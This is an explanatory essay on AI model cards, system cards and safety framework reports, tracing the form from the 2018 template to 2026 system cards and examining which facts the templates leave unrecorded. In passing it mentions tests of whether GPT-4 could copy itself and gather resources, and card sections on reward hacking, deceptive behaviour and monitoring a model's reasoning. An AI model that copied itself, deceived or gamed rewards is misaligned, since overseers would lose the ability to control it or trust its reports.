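# What the Templates of AI Model Cards and System Cards Leave Unrecorded

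## What model cards, system cards and safety framework reports are

A model card is a developer's report on what an AI model is for, how it performed in tests and where it falls short. A system card covers the whole product that people use, including the model, filters, usage rules and monitoring, and much of a present-day system card deals with safety tests. A safety framework report applies a company's standing policy on dangerous abilities to a particular model or period, and states whether a model has reached one of the policy's danger thresholds. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish these documents around the release of a model. The idea goes back to a few papers from 2018 that proposed adapting the documentation of older industries to machine learning (having a program learn a task from examples).

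### Datasheets, nutrition labels and declarations of conformity

Electronic components come with datasheets that list their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes the same for datasets, the collections of text, images or records from which a model learns. It argues that a small quirk in a dataset can spread through a machine learning system, just as a small quirk in a capacitor can matter a great deal in a circuit. The proposed datasheet has seven groups of questions, on motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions include who paid for the dataset and whether the people in it consented. The paper words them to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposes answering them automatically, because the process is meant to make the dataset's creators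 think as they write.

*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) took its analogy from food packaging and proposed a standard display of a dataset's "ingredients" for specialists choosing between datasets. A nutrition label works because it is short and looks the same on every packet, whereas a datasheet can be as long as the component requires. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), likewise describes a label for AI as brief, standardised and comparable.

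*FactSheets*, by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018), builds on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a written assurance that a product meets a standard, usually backed by the supplier's own tests. A FactSheet describes an AI service rather than a single model. A speech-to-speech translation service, for example, may chain together separate models for recognition, translation and speech synthesis, none of which the customer sees. The paper points out that safe components can add up to an unsafe system, and that unsafe components may also add up to a safe one, so a supplier has to test the service as a whole.

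### The nine sections of the model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card. The paper, by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, was presented at a conference in January 2019. It proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages, with test results for each relevant group of people. The proposal responded to errors that had come to light only after products were in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru later studied three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They found near-perfect results for lighter-skinned men and error rates as high as 33% for darker-skinned women, as Gebru and colleagues recount.

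They laid out nine sections and filled them in for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the author supplies | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1, a convolutional neural network |
| Intended Use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses out of scope | Cartoon smiles on photos, or describing photos to blind people; not for judging emotion |
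| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that may change performance, and which of them the tests cover | Gender and age group; no public smile dataset covered the other factors, such as skin type |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, treatment of uncertainty, and the reasons for each choice | Four error rates with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation Data | Test datasets, why the author chose them, and any preprocessing | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
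| Training Data | The same for the training data where possible, otherwise at least its spread across groups | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors in combination | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, stakes for human life, risks and harms, steps to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures |
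| Caveats and Recommendations | Anything left over, such as groups missing from the tests | No data on race or skin type; only two gender classes |

Each entry can be short and definite because the smile detector is a classifier that only gives each photograph one of two labels. A tester who knows the right label for every photograph can count the correct "smiling" labels (true positives, TP), the wrong ones (false positives, FP), and the smiles that the model missed (false negatives, FN). These counts give the false discovery rate, FP / (FP + TP), which is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP), which is the share of real smiles that the model misses. Mitchell and colleagues found a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, and a higher false negative rate for men as a whole. A developer can act on these results,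 for example by training the model further on pictures of older men.

Results for combinations of groups matter as much as results for single groups, because average error rates for "women" and for "darker skin" can hide a higher error rate for women with darker skin. The card therefore has a separate prompt for intersectional results. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 1976 case in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others sued General Motors over its hiring and lost. The company had hired white women as secretaries and Black men for the factory. The judges reasoned that because it hired many women and many Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women.

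The other worked example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a program that scores how toxic an online comment is. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did better. As in the first example, there is one task, one kind of output and a comparison across groups of people.

A general-purpose chatbot fits this form poorly. It writes code, answers medical questions and translates letters, so "primary intended uses" could mean almost anything, and most of its output can't be scored against a list of correct labels. Misuse has no section of its own. The closest is Ethical Considerations, which covers possible harms, who might suffer them, and how likely and how large they are. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that their sections "are not intended to be complete or exhaustive", that authors could tailor them, and that the framework could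 serve for any trained model. But they designed the form in detail for classifiers and scoring programs, and chatbot developers later had to build most of their safety sections themselves.

The format still spread. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, adopted model cards, and by late 2025 the model card and datasheet papers each had more than 2,000 citations, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025).

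### How the system card arose

In February 2022, Meta used the name "system card" for a pilot that explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a person's feed, which is rather different from what the name now suggests. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argued that model cards give an incomplete picture because models rarely work alone. An image classifier, for example, may serve one system that removes harmful posts and another that recommends pleasant ones. The accompanying technical paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, specified a diagram of the system's parts, a model card for each model inside it, and a walkthrough that follows an example input to the final ranking. Meta hoped that non-experts would read the result, and it published 22 such cards in June 2023 (Meta, 2023). *System Cards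 for AI-Based Decision-Making for Public Policy* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022), an academic proposal that also appeared in early 2022, applied the term to AI that supports government decisions.

The system card as a safety report comes from OpenAI. When the company previewed its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, it published its early findings on the model's risks and on what it had done about them. A press article in the AI Incident Database calls this the "Risks and Limitations" document. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) links to a DALL·E 2 "System Card". Fakier's blog post on the history of system cards, *System Cards Go Hard*, lists the DALL·E 2 document as "possibly" the first of its kind.

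The system card took its present form with GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* cites both model cards and system cards as inspiration in a footnote, which explains that the analysis often covers usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model. OpenAI listed 12 areas of risk, including false statements, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity and economic effects. It engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe the model, and compared an early version with minimal safety measures to the version it launched. Comparison between groups of people, which was central to the 2018 design, was now one of the 12 topics. OpenAI conceded in another footnote that its list was not an ideal taxonomy and that admitting this would not stop the list from favouring some framings of the risks over others.

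Much of what belongs under Model Details and Training Data was missing from the card. OpenAI had appended it to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), in which it declined to disclose the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation used to train it or how the dataset was built, citing competition and safety. Mitchell and colleagues had allowed for this by stating, in their Model Details section, that developers need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

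One of the GPT-4 experiments was an early example of a *dangerous-capability test*, which checks whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes results on Vending-Bench, where the model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Some benchmarks, such as a set of hacking tasks, can also serve as dangerous-capability tests. A *safeguard* is a measure that a developer adds to prevent harm. One safeguard in OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a program that reads each request and can block it before the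 system starts drawing.

### Safety frameworks and their reports

The GPT-4 card reported what OpenAI had found but did not link particular results to particular consequences. Developers began to fill that gap in 2023 with safety frameworks, which are standing policies that name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and specify what the company must do when a model reaches one. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

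Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still released it, with safeguards that at first limited its security work to defensive tasks such as reviewing code and blocked it from creating exploits, the programs attackers use to break into systems.

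The third kind of document is the written finding that a safety framework requires for each model. It is often a chapter of the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its summary with the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy and the finding that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. The finding can also be published separately, as in Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a blog review of the system card that followed in September, treats the report and the card as companion reading.

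### Who writes them, when, and for whom

Developers write all three kinds of document about their own products, largely from their own tests. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They also wanted outside audits. Developers do bring in outsiders, but generally choose them themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of recruiting experts for GPT-4 probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

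Developers test a model before release and publish its card at release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting experts to test it the same month. OpenAI ran an internal adversarial test of the launch version on March 10, 2023, and released the model and its card later that month. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI likewise promised details of its tests in the system card "at launch". In the original design, the card comes after the decision to release. Mitchell and colleagues meant it to accompany a model once a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. Developers may make small corrections after publication. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card in June 2026, Anthropic corrected the labels on several figures and credited an outside contributor to one test. Developers began publishing these documents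 voluntarily, though some laws now require it.

Nobody has settled who these documents are for. Mitchell and colleagues hoped to serve engineers, buyers, policymakers and the people a model affects, all within two pages. When NTIA asked for comments, Hugging Face described documentation for prospective users, the Association for Computing Machinery named experts and trained members of the community, Mozilla wanted a starting point for regulators' investigations, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted something an average person could understand. The documents have since grown, and the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, which in practice is too long for most of those readers.

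The names don't reliably indicate what the documents contain. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, while Google puts similar material in model cards, as *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) notes. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls Anthropic's system card a "model card", and Meta still uses "system card" for explanations aimed at the public. A card also doesn't always correspond to one model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers a new model family, GPT-5.2, and refers to earlier cards for most of the safety measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms with different safeguards.

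Developers often cite Mitchell and colleagues as their template, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of documents from five developers, still calls the 2018 proposal the "conceptual baseline". But the information developers put under its headings varies widely. NTIA compared two of Meta's cards. For its language model LLaMA, Meta broke the training data down by source, stating that 67% came from one collection of web pages. For LLaMA 2, it wrote only of a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". NTIA concluded that such differences make it hard for readers to tell whether a developer deliberately concealed information or did not know it.

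## When an omission is caused by the template

A fact may be missing from a card because the developer hid it, because the developer didn't know it, or because the card had no place for it. The third case is a *structural omission*, which is information that stays unrecorded even when a candid author fills in every field, because no field covers it or the relevant field is too coarse to capture it. A *field* is one item of information that a document of a given kind should contain. A *template* is the whole set of sections and fields, whether someone prescribed them or authors copied them from earlier documents.

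A template causes an omission if the fact would still be missing after an author who knows everything the company knows filled in every field fully and truthfully but added nothing else. The result depends on the template. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared three documentation formats and found that only IBM's FactSheets include a question about how the developer will keep a model accurate over time. The same author would therefore record this information on a FactSheet but omit it from a 2018 model card.

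A template can also include a field but ask for too little detail. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scoring of how much AI companies disclose, used to give a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that some descriptions that earned the point were useless, such as "text generation", which was too broad. An honest company could therefore have earned the point while telling readers almost nothing. The 2025 edition requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

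Four other gaps look the same to a reader who has only the finished document, but they call for different remedies.

| Why the fact is missing | Example | Would a better field help? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural omission | Plans for keeping the model accurate, on a 2018 model card | Yes, if the developer has the fact or can get it |
| The developer left a field blank on purpose | GPT-4's size | No |
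| Nobody measured it | The smile detector's error rates by skin type | Only if it prompts someone to measure |
| The company has a record but never published it | Facts that companies first released when the Index team asked | Often |
| The entry is false or vague | Meta's "new mix of data from publicly available sources" for LLaMA 2 | It can reduce vagueness, but it can't stop a false answer |

### Training data and leaked test questions

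Training data is the best-known gap in these documents, and most of that gap comes from companies' choices rather than the template. The 2018 model card has a Training Data section, so a company that names no datasets has left them out on purpose. A willing company can provide this information, as IBM did. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, which contains IBM's answers for the Index, lists the company's five largest sources of public data and the four suppliers that license data to it. The report describes how IBM pays three of them and explains that its contract with the fourth, Webhose, forbids it to disclose the terms.

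Some of IBM's answers include details that the 2018 section would not have prompted. IBM estimates that 80% of its non-code training data is in English and 2.3% in French, and that 40% of its data concerns finance and business. It also names the AI models that generated its synthetic training data, including Mixtral and Phi-3.5, which other companies built. Someone filling in the 2018 section could honestly write "synthetic instruction data" and consider the field complete.

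The names of those models matter because a model that learns from another model's output may pick up its habits of refusal or its moral framing. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, call this a hidden heritage problem, because a company that builds on the model can't tell where the model's safety behaviour came from. They found that developers rarely disclose such influences in any standard way. Developers who leave out their datasets are therefore usually refusing to disclose them, but the template may well be why they don't name the models behind the data.

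Overlap between training and test data is a harder case. If a model's training data included the test questions, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. The 2018 card has sections for training data and evaluation data, but no field for how much of one appears in the other. This didn't matter for the smile detector, because its dataset came already divided into training and test portions. But a language model trained on a large part of the web may have been trained on the test questions too. The candid author could describe both datasets accurately and readers still wouldn't know the overlap, so by the test above this is a structural omission.

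In 2025, Wan and colleagues added a question about the overlap between training and test data to the Index, and none of the 13 companies met the standard, so the missing field can't be the only cause. Companies have a motive to stay silent, since a large overlap would cast doubt on their published scores. But they may also never have measured it. The team sent out its questions after the models had been built and released, and gave companies four to six weeks to answer, so they would mostly have reported what they already had on file. IBM met every other indicator about capabilities, so it seems more likely that it never measured the overlap than that it withheld the result. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies to a company that declined to answer 30 other questions.

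### The argument that templates cause omissions

The general argument rests on three premises:

1. Authors write to the fields in front of them.
2. Developers rarely collect information that has no field.
3. Readers take silence about a risk to mean that there is no risk.

If all three hold, a topic missing from the template will also be missing from the document, then from what the developer knows, and finally from what outsiders worry about.

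Decent evidence suggests that authors tailor what they write to the template's fields. In 2025 the Index team gave companies a sample answer to each question for the first time. The companies' answers became more uniform, and almost all of IBM's copied the sample's format. Companies may also disclose new facts when asked. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would follow certain security practices to prevent theft of their models. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about these practices, according to an earlier study that Wan and colleagues cite. Once the Index team asked, 8 of its 13 companies disclosed their measures, some for the first time. The two groups of companies are not the same, so the numbers don't measure the effect of asking, but asking probably did have an effect.

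The best objection to blaming the template is that the largest developers don't have a fixed one. Even the 2018 form let authors tailor it. *AI Transparency Atlas*, by Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, compared recent documents from five leading developers and found that each had its own emphasis. OpenAI reported tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Meta covered its model's environmental footprint, and Anthropic assessed its model's welfare, which no standard form required. A developer free to add that topic could also describe its training data, and if it doesn't, its incentives explain the omission better than a template does.

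This objection seems right for every topic the company has already thought about, but it is much weaker for the rest. Freedom to add a section is useful only if someone thinks of the section. People preparing a card to meet a launch date will often start from the previous card, which makes it a template in practice even though nobody prescribed it.

The second premise, that developers rarely collect what has no field, is probably true only of facts that they don't need for their own work and can't reconstruct afterwards. Someone can look up a model's licence or size years later, but nobody can recover a measurement that the team never took or a working detail that no one wrote down at the time. Developers do measure a great deal for their own purposes. When the Index team first asked companies to report on themselves in 2024, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of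 the 100 indicators. They had collected those facts without any public form requiring it, but didn't publish them until a form did. This is evidence against the claim about collection, but it supports the claim that authors write to fit the fields.

Even when a template has a field, developers may not fill it in. The 2018 model card template has a section for the factors that affect a model's accuracy. Puhlfürß and colleagues read ten model cards, five that earlier researchers had praised and five for models then trending on Hugging Face, and found few descriptions of these factors. They found equally little on how developers would keep their models accurate, a topic for which the template has no field. Empty fields are also common in the records of individual evaluations.

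The claim about readers has the least support. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports interviews with people about standard and interactive versions of the document. One interviewee observed that people without training in machine learning don't necessarily know what to look for or what to ask. The interviews also raised the question of how many people would read all the information in advance while on the job. These comments suggest that many readers won't notice a gap, but they don't show that those readers will conclude the model is safe. Experienced readers may instead treat silence as a warning. The three highest scorers in the 2025 Index sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers ask more questions because they take on some of the model's risks. The claim about readers matters for judging how much harm omissions do, but not for deciding whether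 templates cause them.

### Thirteen companies and the same hundred questions

The Index offers the best chance to distinguish omissions caused by the template from those caused by a company's unwillingness to disclose, because every company faces the same questions, on topics from the sources of training data to the protection of whistleblowers. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to report on themselves, half as many as the year before. The team compiled reports for six others from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

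IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the average was about 41. Identical questions can't explain such a spread, but six of the companies never filled in the form, and their low scores may partly reflect how they organise their public documents. It is fairer to compare the seven that completed the form themselves, with the same instructions and sample answers. Their scores still ranged from 31 for Meta to 95 for IBM.

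The companies often made their refusals explicit. For 27 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose information on 33, and Google on 30. Google sometimes gave specific reasons, arguing for example that the amount of computation used in training, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. The companies withheld this information on purpose, so a better template would not lead them to disclose it.

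Wan and colleagues conclude that "organizational choice" drives much of the variation. But some companies have more to lose from disclosure than others. IBM put the total cost of building its 8-billion-parameter model at $10 million, so publishing its figures probably reveals little about how to build a frontier model. Wan and colleagues also point out that the companies whose models are thought to have used the most computation are the most secretive about it.

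The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and the team had made several of the others stricter. The list of companies had also changed. Individual answers to unchanged questions are better evidence. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. In 2025, neither company answered the same question. Both must have known the answer, so only their willingness to disclose it can have changed.

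IBM's score also limits how many omissions can be attributed to the form. IBM met 95 of the 100 indicators, so at most five can have gone unmet by every company. These are more likely to have a structural cause, because even the most forthcoming company did not supply the information. They include the overlap between training and test data, and the release of the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat a developer's tests of its safeguards. But another likely reason for not publishing the prompts is that they also show people how to attack the safeguards.

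The Index can't detect anything it has no indicator for, which limits its use for this purpose. Its scoring form is also a template, and it had structural omissions of its own. The first two editions had no questions about synthetic data or the protocols that AI agents use. The team added them in 2025 because the field had changed.

A company's transparency rating can depend heavily on the choice of questions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI shared no information about its training data, its models' risks or its steps to reduce them. Yet *AI Transparency Atlas*, published in the same month as the Index, places xAI among the best providers, with about 80% compliance. Part of the difference is timing, since the Index scored Grok 3 and the Atlas reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1. But the Atlas also gives 45% of its marks for safety tests and critical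 risks, whereas more than a third of the Index concerns the data, computation and other resources used to build the model.

### Cards with headings of the authors' own

Most model cards come from developers who never responded to the Index. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang examined 100 cards on Hugging Face and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use the model appeared under 97 of these names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight.

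Authors may share a rough idea of what belongs in a card even when they share no headings, so varied headings don't rule out a template as the cause of an omission. The 97 names for usage mean that a great many authors thought to write about it. The headings vary much more than the topics do. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test scores and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% bias, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

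The Atlas also used three language models to score the public documentation of 50 models by majority vote. The largest losses were for deceptive behaviour, where the models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points, followed by false statements (124) and child safety (116). None of the three appears in the section headings of the 2018 card, which is consistent with the template causing the omissions. But these topics are also expensive to test and can embarrass the company, so it may have had an incentive to leave them out. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because "absent" covers a refusal, an oversight and a test that nobody ran. Mamirov and his co-authors mostly blame competition, poor coordination between teams and a lack of accountability. Their fourth cause, competing standards, is the only one that concerns the template.

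Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, came closer to measuring what the template leaves out. They had a language model rearrange 48 real cards to fit the 2018 template, with two extra sections for instructions and hardware requirements. Anything that didn't fit went under "Additional Information", which made up 9.8% of the median card, so authors do write things that the template has no place for. However, these were popular cards of at least 1,000 words, whose authors were presumably more diligent than most. The method also misses the more important omissions, the information that an author never wrote down because no heading prompted it.

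The experiment also showed how a form can produce false entries. In 15 of the 48 cards, the language model added unsupported material under Ethical Considerations, and in ten it copied the template's description of the section. A human author facing an empty box may be tempted to do something similar.

Similarities among a developer's cards are another clue that a template caused an omission. Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 75% of their cards had safety-specific fields, though many offered only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content". The cards clustered by developer. Google's and Meta's used many safety and governance terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation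 in how many of these terms its card contained.

We would expect this if each developer reuses its own template, but also if some companies care more about disclosure than others. Comparing developers who use a form with those who don't has the same problem. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) included a baseline of models whose developers did not claim to follow the model card proposal. But developers choose whether to adopt a form, and conscientious ones may be more likely to do so. To separate the effect of the form from differences between developers, researchers would have to randomly assign different forms to similar developers.

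### The count of 32,000 cards

The largest study of the question, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest because it examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Only 32,111 had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained.

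| Section | All cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Hugging Face recommended all these sections, so the template did not cause the gaps. The effort of writing them is a more likely explanation. An internal study at Hugging Face had found that authors considered Limitations one of the two hardest sections to write, and they were filling it in less often.

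In the environmental impact row, 542 of the 639 cards with such a section seem to have got it from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model and write part of its card. Without these tools, the section would have appeared in about 0.3% of cards. Recommending the section had almost no effect on its own, but measuring emissions and filling in the field automatically had a large one. This supports a modest version of the claim about collection, that people record information when doing so takes no effort.

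Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and came to roughly 600 words. The co-author hadn't built these models, which suggests that much of the missing information was easy to find and that the developers had not bothered to include it.

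The researchers then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group. In the second batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. In the first batch of 26 models, they rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group. Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after both batches and would have affected the control group too, which weakens Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. With so few models, chance could easily account for the difference between the batches. Even a clear rise in downloads would only have shown that people prefer models with cards, not whether they noticed what the cards left out.

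## How the sections and the risks they name changed from 2019 to 2026

If authors fit what they write to the headings, changing the headings changes what they record. The headings have changed almost completely. The 2018 template had no section for misuse, but most pages in current system cards are about misuse or the model's own misbehaviour.

Three cards from 2025 fall in the middle of this change: OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Three more are from the second half of 2026: OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which covers the models Astra and Sol.

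| Document | Main sections, in order | Place of the dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|
| Model card template, 2018–2019 | Model Details; Intended Use; Factors; Metrics; Evaluation Data; Training Data; Quantitative Analyses; Ethical Considerations; Caveats and Recommendations | None |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Observed Safety Challenges (12 topics); Deployment Preparation; System Safety | Scattered among the 12 topics |
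| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Safeguards; Agentic Safety; Alignment; Model Welfare; Reward Hacking; Responsible Scaling Policy | Last |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Data and Training; Observed Safety Challenges; Red Teaming and External Assessments; Preparedness | Last before the appendices |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Model Information; Model Data; Implementation and Sustainability; Distribution; Evaluation; Intended Usage and Limitations; Ethics and Content Safety; Frontier Safety | Last, with a separate framework report |
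| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Data and Training; Model Safety; Robustness; Health; Hallucinations; Alignment; Bias; Preparedness | Last |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy; Cyber; Safeguards and Harmlessness; Agentic Safety; Alignment; Model Welfare; Capabilities | First |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Safety Overview, with training data and internal use; Preparedness; Model Safety and Behavior; Alignment and Monitorability | Second |

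Google's card keeps the most from the 2018 design, including a section on intended use. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept little of it, and both have moved the results on dangerous capabilities from the back of the card to the front. OpenAI's chapter on those results, Preparedness, moved from section 10 in September's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to section 2 in the November card.

### What entered and what shrank

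In the GPT-4 card, weapons and cybersecurity were two of 12 topics. The GPT-5.6 card has about eleven pages on each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up or take over AI research). The whole Preparedness chapter takes up about three-fifths of that card's roughly 80 pages. In the GPT-6.2 card, the biology results alone run from page 7 to page 22 (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

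Coverage of alignment, or whether a model pursues the goals its developers and users intend, has grown even faster. OpenAI gave it about 17 pages in July 2026, and in September gave about 50 to alignment and monitorability together. Monitorability is how well an overseer can spot misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic's September card has 49 pages on alignment and 27 on model welfare, which covers the model's apparent distress, its preferences among tasks and its view of its circumstances. Mental health and internal use have much shorter sections. Anthropic's tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating take four pages, and OpenAI described its staff's use of GPT-6 Astra in less than one.

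The main purpose of the 2018 design was to report results for different groups of people, and those results have nearly disappeared. The GPT-5.6 card has a numbered bias section, but it fits on page 32 and contains one test, of "first-person fairness", which checks whether a chatbot's answers change with clues about who the user is, such as a name. The September card drops the bias section that used to come between Alignment and Preparedness, and only Monitorability now separates them. Anthropic still reports the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, on about three pages, but that benchmark tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer, not whether the model works equally well for everyone.

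Some of this is excusable, because a chatbot's answers are harder to score than a smile detector's labels and the user's identity is usually unknown, but these reasons don't apply to health evaluations. The GPT-6 Astra card reports scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. OpenAI adjusts the scores for answer length, because longer answers tend to score higher. On the version for clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 against 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't break these scores down by the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, although all three often appear in medical conversations.

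Two breakdowns of results remain, by language and by age. Anthropic reports performance by language and warns that the quality of Claude's output varies between languages. OpenAI now reports separate results for users under 18, but these test whether the model follows stricter rules for teenagers, not whether it serves them as well as it serves adults.

The GPT-4 card had headings for privacy, economic impacts, overreliance and "acceleration", OpenAI's term for the risk that competition would erode safety standards, but the GPT-5.6 card has no headings for these topics. The 2018 section on caveats, where an author could list whatever the tests had missed, has no counterpart among the main headings of OpenAI's or Anthropic's 2026 cards. Anthropic covers some of this in subsections on the possible blind spots of its automated behaviour tests and on the reliability of its alignment assessment.

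No document in the table has a main section for risks that the developer considered but decided not to test, or for concerns that testers raised but no test measured. A candid author could fill in every heading and still leave both out, so these are structural omissions. They are more serious than a missing benchmark because readers can't judge whether the list of tests was sensible without knowing what the developer left untested.

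### Twenty-two cards side by side

Developers' cards have also become less alike. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards along with release pages and evaluation reports, about 476,000 words in all. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. The overall average can't cover all 22 documents, because 22 of that length would total more than 670,000 words. The three aimed to fit the most useful content of each card onto something the size of a trading card. The resulting site, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, covers 28 models from nine developers, including Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

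Model cards and system cards serve very different purposes. Some consist mainly of capability benchmarks, others mainly of safety tests or reasons for release. Some contain dozens of measurements and others a handful. Even when two developers report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings, so two releases can both have long tables but few results that a reader can compare directly. *GPT-5.6*, a review on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, says that an OpenAI card lacks a lot of what an Anthropic card contains.

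Campsie and colleagues also call Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, the first xAI model to come with extensive documentation. Yet the AI Transparency Atlas gave xAI 80% for its documents on Grok 4.1. A short document can probably score well by touching on the right topics, because a checklist measures coverage, whereas Campsie and colleagues were looking at how much evidence a reader gets.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages in June 2026, and its successor in September ran to about 210, but a shorter card does not by itself show that a developer has become less open.

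### How a listed risk becomes a release decision

The risks that come first in the newest cards are *tracked categories*, which a safety framework requires the developer to test for. Risks on this list get treatment that no others do, and several steps lead from the list to the release decision.

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and set five conditions for tracking a risk. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met the conditions.

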